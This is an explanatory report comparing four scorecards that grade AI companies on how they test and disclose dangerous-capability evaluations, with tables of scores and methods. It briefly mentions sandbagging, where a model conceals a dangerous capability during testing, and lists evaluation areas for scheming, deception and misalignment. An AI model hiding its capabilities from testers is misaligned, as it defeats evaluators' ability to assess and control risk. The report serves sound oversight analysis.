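# Scorecards that grade AI companies on how openly they evaluate their models

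## What do these scorecards grade, and who publishes them?

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades that an outside group gives several AI companies on the same criteria. The companies that build large general-purpose models and receive these grades include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a changing list of others. Part of each grade depends on how a company tests its models for danger and what it publishes about the tests.

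A Stanford-led research team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Stanford index), which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index (the FLI index), in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, gives companies' written safety policies percentage scores. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, grading companies on their safety actions until September 2025.

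### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of what testers look for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human guidance, in some cases for $50 or less per run.

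In biology and chemistry, testers often compare a model with human specialists. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that models gave troubleshooting help for laboratory experiments that was up to 90% better than that of human experts. This kind of comparison measures what the model knows. Finding out whether an untrained person could do more harm with the model requires a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment in which some people attempt a harmful or stand-in task with AI help and others attempt it without.

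The result of any such test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make, with tools, prompts, computing time or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists as one of those elements an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. A model that writes a working exploit has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had too few attempts or no means of running code. If Mythos had been given one try at each program and no tools, it would probably have found far fewer flaws, and the published result would have looked reassuring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's detailed assessment (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also mentions that a model might conceal a dangerous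 capability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Readers can therefore learn little from a low score unless they know how the testers got it.

Companies report their evaluations in a system card (also called a model card), which is published with a model and describes its capabilities and limitations, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that covers many models and sets out which risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, these frameworks typically cover how the company identifies and assesses risks, its thresholds, its safeguards, the conditions under which it would pause, and who decides.

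A framework's threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop. Stelling and colleagues measure real frameworks against a reference framework that pairs each risk threshold with a protection threshold. If a measure of risk reaches a set level (for example, a model can now give real help to someone making a pathogen), a measure of protection must reach a matching level. If the company cannot reach it, development or deployment pauses until it can. The framework sets the threshold, an evaluation shows whether the model has crossed it, and the system card reports the result publicly. Real frameworks are often much vaguer than this, and that vagueness is a large part of what SaferAI's ratings measure.

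### Why outsiders want a grade

System cards can run to hundreds of pages, and customers, journalists and legislators rarely read them. Comparing companies takes a great deal of work, because it means reading every company's documents with the same questions in mind. Stelling and colleagues gave 780 separate scores to twelve companies, supporting each with reasons and quotations from the company's framework. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the Stanford index took its team a year.

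People want the results for different reasons. A business that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know whether it can do so safely, and a consumer needs to understand the model's limits or seek redress for harm. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave both reasons when the first edition launched. In it, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's founders, also argued that regulators cannot even ask the right questions without such information. Investors want to know how exposed a company is to AI-related risk. Journalists can report the results in a few lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported FLI's ranking, with the leader's grade and the names of the three companies that failed.

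Safety frameworks now have legal weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody has yet settled what counts as a violation. Three bills before the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to run an evaluation program for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

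### Disclosure, practice, promises and evidence

A grader looking at biology uplift trials can ask about disclosure (whether the company published the design and results), practice (whether it ran a trial at all before releasing the model, and ran it well), or promises (whether its safety framework had committed it to a trial). The grader can also ask whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, for instance that the model adds little to what a novice could find online.

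A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It can promise a trial and skip it, or run a good one and keep the results private. It can also publish every detail of a trial that had too few participants to detect a serious effect, and so score well on disclosure with little evidence for its safety claim.

The Stanford index grades disclosure, and its founders chose not to rate corporate responsibility. Stanford HAI gives the example of a company that earns a point for revealing that it does not pay its workers a living wage. Similarly, a company can score by frankly describing a weak evaluation. Most of the 100 questions are not about danger. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power.

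SaferAI's raters read a company's safety framework and score the commitments in it. Stelling and colleagues note, as a limitation of their method, that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. AI Lab Watch mainly grades companies' practices. Stein-Perlman listed actions that AI companies should take, then assessed what the companies were doing.

The FLI index is harder to place because it leans toward practice but also grades promises and disclosure. Its Risk Assessment domain, which holds the indicators (single criteria) on evaluations, covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". One of these indicators concerns external testing, in which people who do not work for the company test a model before release. Another concerns independent review, an outside check of whether the company's own evaluations were sound and accurately reported. Of the index's five other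 domains, one grades safety frameworks, which are promises, and another grades information sharing. Disclosure also counts within the Risk Assessment domain, since the Future of Life Institute defines its elicitation indicator by how transparently companies share their elicitation strategy. A company that elicits well and says nothing about it would presumably do badly on that indicator.

The remaining question, whether the evidence supports the safety claims, has received the least attention. Stein-Perlman examined it on a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, and described the site in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* as almost the only analysis of companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on September 1, 2025.

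A company's standing can depend heavily on which of these things a scorecard grades. Anthropic came first in SaferAI's December 2025 assessment and in the July 2026 FLI index, but Wan and colleagues put it in the middle group of the Stanford index. IBM has the highest score ever given in the Stanford index, but FLI does not grade it.

### The four projects

The Stanford index is a joint project of two Stanford institutes, the MIT Media Lab and a technology policy center at Princeton, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the first edition, in October 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies. Since the second edition, in May 2024, it has asked companies to submit their own reports. For the third edition, it contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of the 13 (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) submitted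 no report, so the team gathered their information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed.

FLI is also an advocacy group, which shows in some of its 37 indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Seven outside experts assign the grades, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who coauthored the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI's staff collect the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

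SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced the system, describes a scale that ran to 5, with "strong" risk management starting above 4. SaferAI now uses percentages. Its criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI also gave FLI its indicators and underlying evidence for the safety frameworks part of the FLI index, though FLI's panel did the scoring. When the two agree about a framework, their agreement therefore doesn't count as two separate findings.

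Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". A rebuilt version followed in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) described the site as mostly a collection of information, but defended the scores in the comments as much better than nothing. FLI still uses the site's record of companies' technical safety research.

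| | Stanford index | FLI index | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| First edition | October 2023 | November 2024 | October 2024 | April 2024 |
| Latest edition | Third, December 2025 | Fourth, July 2026 | Update of July 2026 | Last update September 15, 2025 |
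| Companies | 13 | 9 | 12 (December 2025 paper) | Frontier AI developers |
| Evidence | Company reports; the team's own searches | Public documents, news reports, company survey | Published safety frameworks | Information collected by the author |
| Form of grade | Points out of 100 | Letters, A+ to F | Percentages | Percentages |
| Mainly grades | Disclosure | Practice, with some promises and disclosure | Promises | Practice; evidence for safety claims on a companion site |

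These are the current editions as of early December 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still lists its summer edition on its home page, and Stanford's site still lists the December 2025 paper as the newest. FLI published editions in July and December of 2025, so a fifth may come soon. The date for SaferAI's latest update comes from FLI.

The dates matter because the companies' models and policies change quickly. FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its grades cover the first months of a year in which FLI says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or revised fuller safety frameworks. The Stanford index covers disclosures from 2025. AI Lab Watch's grades are best read as a record of where companies stood in September 2025, before the release of Mythos and every other 2026 model.

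## What does the Stanford index show about the disclosure of evaluations?

Ten of the Stanford index's 100 indicators concern model evaluation, and companies do worse on these than on the rest of the index. In the 2025 edition, the 13 companies earned 36 of 130 points on the ten indicators, or 28%, compared with an average of about 41% for the whole index. A third of those 36 points came from publishing tests of what a model can do, which companies also use in their marketing. Few companies published results about risk, and only one gave outsiders the means to repeat its risk tests.

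### How the team scores a company

The team wrote the 2025 indicators between January and March 2025, and outside reviewers and an advisory board then checked them. Wan and colleagues sort the indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as usage rules, monitoring and effects on society.

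Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted in late April 2025 agreed to take part: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, and Writer, which sells models to businesses. Each company chose its flagship model in consultation with the team, then had four weeks, or up to six with an extension, to write a report addressing all 100 indicators.

The team considered the other six companies in the index too significant to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself. It used only what the companies had made public on their websites and in code repositories, system cards, research papers and regulatory filings. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, answers the first question, on how the company acquires its data, with a passage from the Claude 4 system card.

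While the researchers worked, an AI agent built on Claude 4 independently searched the same companies' official sites, with up to ten web searches per indicator, and the team then compared the findings. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It did best on downstream topics, where the facts are scattered over many pages, and worst on upstream topics, which require close reading of a few technical documents. On the model indicators, which include those on evaluation, the agent and the researchers were more evenly matched. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so researchers reviewed everything it found, and no AI system set a score.

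Two team members independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They agreed about nine times in ten and settled the rest by discussion. A company's total is the number of 1s. The team then sent all 13 companies their provisional scores with reasons, and most companies gained points by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. The final scores came out in December 2025, and Wan and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

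The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), these included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3. If a company has changed its reporting habits since then, its score would not reflect the change until the next edition.

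### What earns a point

For each indicator, the team wrote a standard and an example answer that would meet it. The table below paraphrases the standards for the ten evaluation indicators, which appear in full in the report IBM submitted. "Mitigations" are the safeguards a company trains into a model.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies with the point (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | Measured results for several capabilities, published at release | 12 |
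| Reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Open-source code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce all the results | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | For every capability test reported, how much of it also appears in the training data, and how the company measured this | 0 |
| Risks evaluation | Measured results for most of the risks on the company's own list, published at release | 4 |
| Reproducibility of risks evaluation | Open-source code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce all the results | 1 |
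| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Names of outside testers, the terms of their work and any payments, or a statement that there were no such testers | 2 |
| External risk evaluation | Statistics on everyone the company contracts to evaluate risks, or a statement that it has no such contracts | 5 |
| Mitigations efficacy | Risk results before and after mitigations, or a statement that the company does not mitigate risk in this way | 3 |
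| Reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Open-source code and prompts, or a statement that the company does not mitigate risk | 0 |
| Risk thresholds | Which harms the company scores, how it scores them and what result would delay or block a release, or a statement that it has no explicit thresholds | 7 |

The counts in the table come from Wan and colleagues, except the one for pre-deployment risk evaluation, which is worked out from the companies' scores. The index's Risks group has five indicators: the four in the table on risk evaluation and outside testers, and one for listing the risks the company considered. Nine companies earned at least one point in the group, and all nine had listed their risks. Subtracting the points for the other four indicators leaves IBM and Writer with one point each, which must be for pre-deployment risk evaluation.

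Reproducibility has the strictest standard. Earlier editions didn't specify clearly how much a company had to publish, so the team now requires both the code that runs a test and the prompts (the text testers give the model). The code can differ from what the company uses internally, but it has to produce the same results.

Other standards give companies a lot of leeway. A company earns the point for capabilities evaluation with a "clear, but potentially incomplete, evaluation of multiple capabilities". The point for risks evaluation requires "precise quantifications of the model's behavior", but the company chooses which risks to list and can leave some untested. A company that lists seven mild risks and measures four meets the standard, while one that lists seven risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but measures three does not.

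A company can also earn five of the ten points by disclosing that it has not done the work they cover. This makes sense in an index of transparency, since it is important for customers to know if no outsider tested a model. But a company that earns the point for risk thresholds, for example, may not have any.

None of the ten indicators covers elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. A company could earn the same point whether its testers spent weeks on this or gave the model one attempt at each task. The standards also don't require a company to explain why its results show that the model is safe to release.

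### What companies disclosed

Every company except Midjourney, which makes an image generator, published capability results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts for them. Wan and colleagues question how much readers should trust the other companies' results, because small differences in how a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is run can change the score a lot.

The lack of figures on train-test overlap is another reason for doubt. Developers train models on text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. If the training data contain a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may repeat memorized answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. Developers can check for this with n-gram matching, a search for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. In the team's example of a good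 answer, the overlap is 1.6% for a coding test and 9% for a test of using software tools, so a reader would know to treat the second result with more caution.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they usually can't check how much of it overlaps with the test data. No company supplied these figures. IBM said it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models and would report it for Granite 4.

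Overlap between training and test data can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. Memorized answers make a model look more capable on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which errs on the side of caution. But if a test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, earlier training on the same requests would make it look safer than it is. The overlap indicator applies only to capability tests, so a company can earn full marks on risk without addressing overlap in its risk evaluations.

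Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap in disclosure between capabilities and risks to commercial incentives: good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

Some of the gap may also come from timing. Google did not get the point for risks evaluation, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, and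 judged all three reports comparatively detailed for the time. It used STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests, and marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The Stanford index scores each indicator only 1 or 0, so Google's late report received the same score on this one as no report would have.

Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. This standard may be unreasonable for dangerous-capability evaluations. Detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do so, and if they were online, developers might accidentally train later models on them. A company that withholds its questions for these reasons gets the same 0 as one that simply prefers secrecy.

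Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed whom they contract to evaluate risks. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not earn the point for pre-deployment risk evaluation, which also requires companies to disclose the terms of the testing. The terms matter because a company that pays its testers and decides whether to publish their findings can keep bad results private. IBM disclosed that it pays two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its models before release and report the results to IBM. It also gives early access to two groups that run public rankings of models, and can decide not to publish the results after seeing them. IBM earned the point because it disclosed these terms, whether or not they are good.

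Wan and colleagues probably credit too many companies with disclosing how well their mitigations work. They list Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, but IBM's answer contains no such results. IBM says it doesn't measure risk before safety training because the model cannot yet follow instructions, so the usual tests don't suit it. The team accepted this explanation for the efficacy point but rejected it for the reproducibility point, where the exception is narrower. At most two companies therefore disclosed before-and-after figures.

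Seven companies earned the point for risk thresholds. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI were among the six that did not.

### Total scores and evaluation scores

A company could publish nothing about its evaluations and still score 90 out of 100. The table shows how weakly a company's total score is related to its disclosure of evaluations. The last column counts nine of the ten evaluation indicators. It leaves out risk thresholds because Wan and colleagues give the number of companies but don't name all of them.

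| Company | Total score | Score in the Risks group | Evaluation points (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0 |
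| xAI | 14 | 0% | 1 |

Writer's total score is twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI disclosed more about its evaluations. OpenAI would still be ahead on evaluations if Writer had earned the point for thresholds and OpenAI had not. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same score on risk, though their totals range from 35 to 66.

Most of the difference between the totals comes from the upstream indicators. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three at most. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold this information because copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data and because they regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. A reader who wants to know how a company tests for danger will therefore learn more from the individual indicators than from the total.

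The low scores for Chinese companies may partly reflect the index's methods. The team had a Chinese speaker make an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it acknowledges that it may have missed information that is hard to find with English Google searches. It also says that some indicators may assume American or Western ways of overseeing companies.

Anthropic's result on risk suggests that a company's refusal to write a report matters less for evaluations than elsewhere in the index. The team wrote Anthropic's report from public documents, and Anthropic still tied for second in the Risks group. Companies normally publish their evaluations in system cards, but they seldom publish things like organization charts unless someone asks. On 59% of the upstream indicators, compared with 17% of the model indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

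### What IBM's first place means

IBM received a perfect score on risk, but the seven risks it lists cover a narrow set of harms: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. The list omits biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting outside human control, although the team's example answer includes bioweapons design and cybersecurity.

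IBM measured the seven risks with AttaQ, a public set of hostile questions compiled by its own researchers. IBM's model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each risk, where higher is safer. IBM's risk threshold is an average of 0.8 on the same test, and it holds back any model that scores lower. The published results are for Granite 3.0, but the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.

Google, by contrast, scored 20%. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included chemical and biological tests, as did the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4. A reader worried about severe harm would learn more from any of these three reports than from IBM's, but all three companies rank below IBM on risk.

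IBM may have had less need for such tests. The Granite model at issue is small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and IBM estimates that it cost about $10 million to build. IBM reports that it scored about 8% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students. Wan and colleagues note that other models reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same period. A model as weak as Granite probably couldn't do much to help someone make a pathogen, but this is a guess that IBM could have tested with a short dangerous-capability evaluation.

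IBM also has commercial reasons to be open. It sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about the models they build on. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues also say that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in", and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's examples. They disclose that the Stanford centers behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, but say these did not affect the scoring.

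IBM's lead therefore shows that a company can answer nearly all of the team's questions and stay in business. But IBM may not test for danger more thoroughly than Anthropic or OpenAI, and publishing everything IBM publishes might harm those companies more than it harms IBM.

Soon after the first edition appeared, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) disputed whether the index measured the right thing. Introducing the critique, Nathan Lambert described transparency as "openness in good faith" and argued that the index had defined it in a way that suited technology companies. IBM's results support both sides of the dispute. Its public prompts let anyone repeat its risk tests, which is openness by most definitions, but it also earned a point for the effect of its mitigations by explaining why it had not measured that effect.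 Lambert later reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition.

### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues call the latest change a deterioration, and Stanford HAI announced it under a headline about decline. Stanford CRFM notes that the 2025 average is still four points higher than in 2023.

Much of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, with an average score of less than 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024, but the Stanford team wrote them in 2025. The average for the other seven fell by about two points.

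| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

It isn't clear that Anthropic and Mistral should be excluded from the comparison. Reports written by the index team scored about half as high as reports written by companies, partly because companies used their own reports to release unpublished information. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on information that has to be public, such as a model's terms of use, so who wrote the report should make little difference. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 points, and the others averaged 3.5.

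The average for the seven companies also combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The other five lost points, including Meta, which fell 29, and OpenAI, which fell 14, but the typical drop was modest.

The changes to the indicators are a bigger problem for the comparison. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The team introduced 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many of the changes made points harder to get. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after the model's initial training. Other changes made points easier to get. A company can now name its top five data sources instead of all of them, and can earn some points by identifying another firm that holds the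 missing information. Scoring the 2025 reports against the 2024 indicators would show how much of the fall came from the new rules, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this.

The index shows no usable trend in the disclosure of evaluations between 2024 and 2025 because its indicators changed. The 2025 edition added one indicator for train-test overlap and two for outside evaluators, made the standard for reproducibility stricter, and combined three earlier groups into the Risks group. The only pattern that holds in every edition is that companies share less about their models' risks than about their capabilities.

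Better evidence of a retreat comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 and stopped answering it in 2025, because new indicators can't explain those changes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs withdrew the size of its training data and its figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card explained how the company detects and bans users who break its rules, but its o3 system card has far less on the subject. However, these examples mostly concern training and usage rules, and Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations, without counting how often companies withdrew or added information.

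Meta's case is the most relevant to evaluations. The company published no technical report for Llama 4, and developers normally describe their tests in detail in such a report. Meta lost 13 points in the model domain, which contains all ten evaluation indicators. Its only point in the Risks group was for listing the risks it had considered.

Meta and OpenAI also fell in the rankings. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, they ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The new indicators are less likely to explain a change in ranking than a change in the average, because each year's questions were the same for all six companies, though the new questions may have suited some companies better than others. From 2023 to 2025, the average for the six rose from 36 to 43, mainly because AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27.

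## How does the Future of Life Institute grade evaluation practice, and what did it find in 2026?

Reviewers for the FLI index judge how well a company tests its models, while graders for the Stanford index check whether it disclosed particular facts. In July 2026, FLI's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received in that part of the index. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

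### How the panel grades

FLI chose the nine companies mainly from an April 2026 ranking of models by Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff put the evidence into grading sheets, one for each of the index's six domains. For every indicator, the sheet gives a definition, the reason it matters, any relevant laws and a summary of what each company has done. The seven reviewers received the sheets on June 3, the day FLI stopped collecting evidence.

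Volunteer reviewers give each company one letter grade for each domain. They don't score the 37 indicators separately, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets no weights, so one reviewer can treat human uplift trials as decisive while another gives them little thought. FLI says not every reviewer grades every domain. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade. It publishes some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

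Evaluations belong to the Risk Assessment domain, which makes up one sixth of the overall grade. A company that improved from an F to an A in this domain would gain about two thirds of a point overall, roughly the gap between Google DeepMind (2.01) and Anthropic (2.66). The overall ranking can therefore differ from the ranking on evaluations. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed Risk Assessment but rank above xAI overall, largely because they got a C- in the domain on current harms, which xAI failed.

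The Information Sharing domain's ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), which voluntary pledges it has signed, how it reports serious incidents and what positions it takes on legislation. None of the ten covers the disclosure of evaluations, so Anthropic's B+ in this domain is weak evidence about its tests.

### What counts as evidence

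The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators, three on a company's own testing and three on the role of outsiders.

| Indicator | What FLI asks reviewers to look for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement, and deception or unintended goals |
| Elicitation | A clear account of the computing time, tools, prompts and further training that testers used |
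| Human uplift trials | Controlled studies of people with and without AI help, on realistic tasks, with the model's safety filters off and the methods published |
| Independent review | Outside experts who check the accuracy and quality of the company's own evaluations and its reading of the results |
| External testing before release | Outside testers with substantial access and the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings |
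| Bug bounties | Rewards for outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave |

FLI also gives reviewers a grading scale. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong independent review, a C means partial assessments with "little external input", and an F means no credible assessment. But the scale also covers how well the company controls serious harms, and an A requires "no serious harm potential". Read literally, this would deny an A to a company whose excellent tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen. A Risk Assessment grade therefore reflects both the quality of the tests and the safety of the model.

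### The grades and the models behind them

The table shows the Risk Assessment grades in FLI's last two editions, along with the overall grades for 2026.

| Company | Model assessed in 2026 | Risk Assessment, December 2025 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | B | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | B | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C+ | C |
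| Meta | Muse Spark | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | D+ | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | D | F | D- |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Not graded | F | F |

FLI names OpenAI as the leader in Risk Assessment, although the top three companies have the same letter grade. In July it published only letter grades, without the numerical domain scores it had included in December, so readers can't tell how large OpenAI's lead is.

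Some of these models were not their companies' most capable. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. FLI assessed xAI from the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, though it used the newer Grok 4.3 in its benchmark comparisons. Some of the other models were soon out of date. Axios reported the grades on July 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It also covers the releases of Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1.

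### Which dangers the companies tested for

FLI's staff sorted the companies' tests into five risk areas. They wrote "Not Mentioned" where they found nothing in a company's documents, which could mean the company didn't run a test or kept the results private.

| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
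| Google DeepMind | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| OpenAI | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not Mentioned |
| Meta | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not Mentioned |
| xAI | Tested | Tested | Not Mentioned | Tested | Tested with misalignment |
| Z.ai | No details | Public benchmark only | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |

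Two reviewers said OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, but in the table Anthropic and Google DeepMind each cover one more area than OpenAI. The reviewers may have meant the number of tests within each area. For cyberattacks alone, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could solve hacking puzzles, exploit known software flaws, break into 15 simulated networks, and find flaws in widely used software, including browsers, in an open-ended search.

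In biology and chemistry, the four leading companies reached different conclusions. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in its framework. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Opus 4.7, and required strong safeguards because it found it hard to be confident whether the model could help someone make known weapons. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack if released without safeguards. After adding them, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

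Google DeepMind, however, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold, an early-warning level set below the main threshold. It said the model gives accurate and actionable information but leaves out too much detail at critical stages. Gemini may be less dangerous than the other three models, or Google DeepMind may have set a higher bar. The Future of Life Institute lists the four conclusions side by side, but the reviewers don't say in their published comments which explanation is right.

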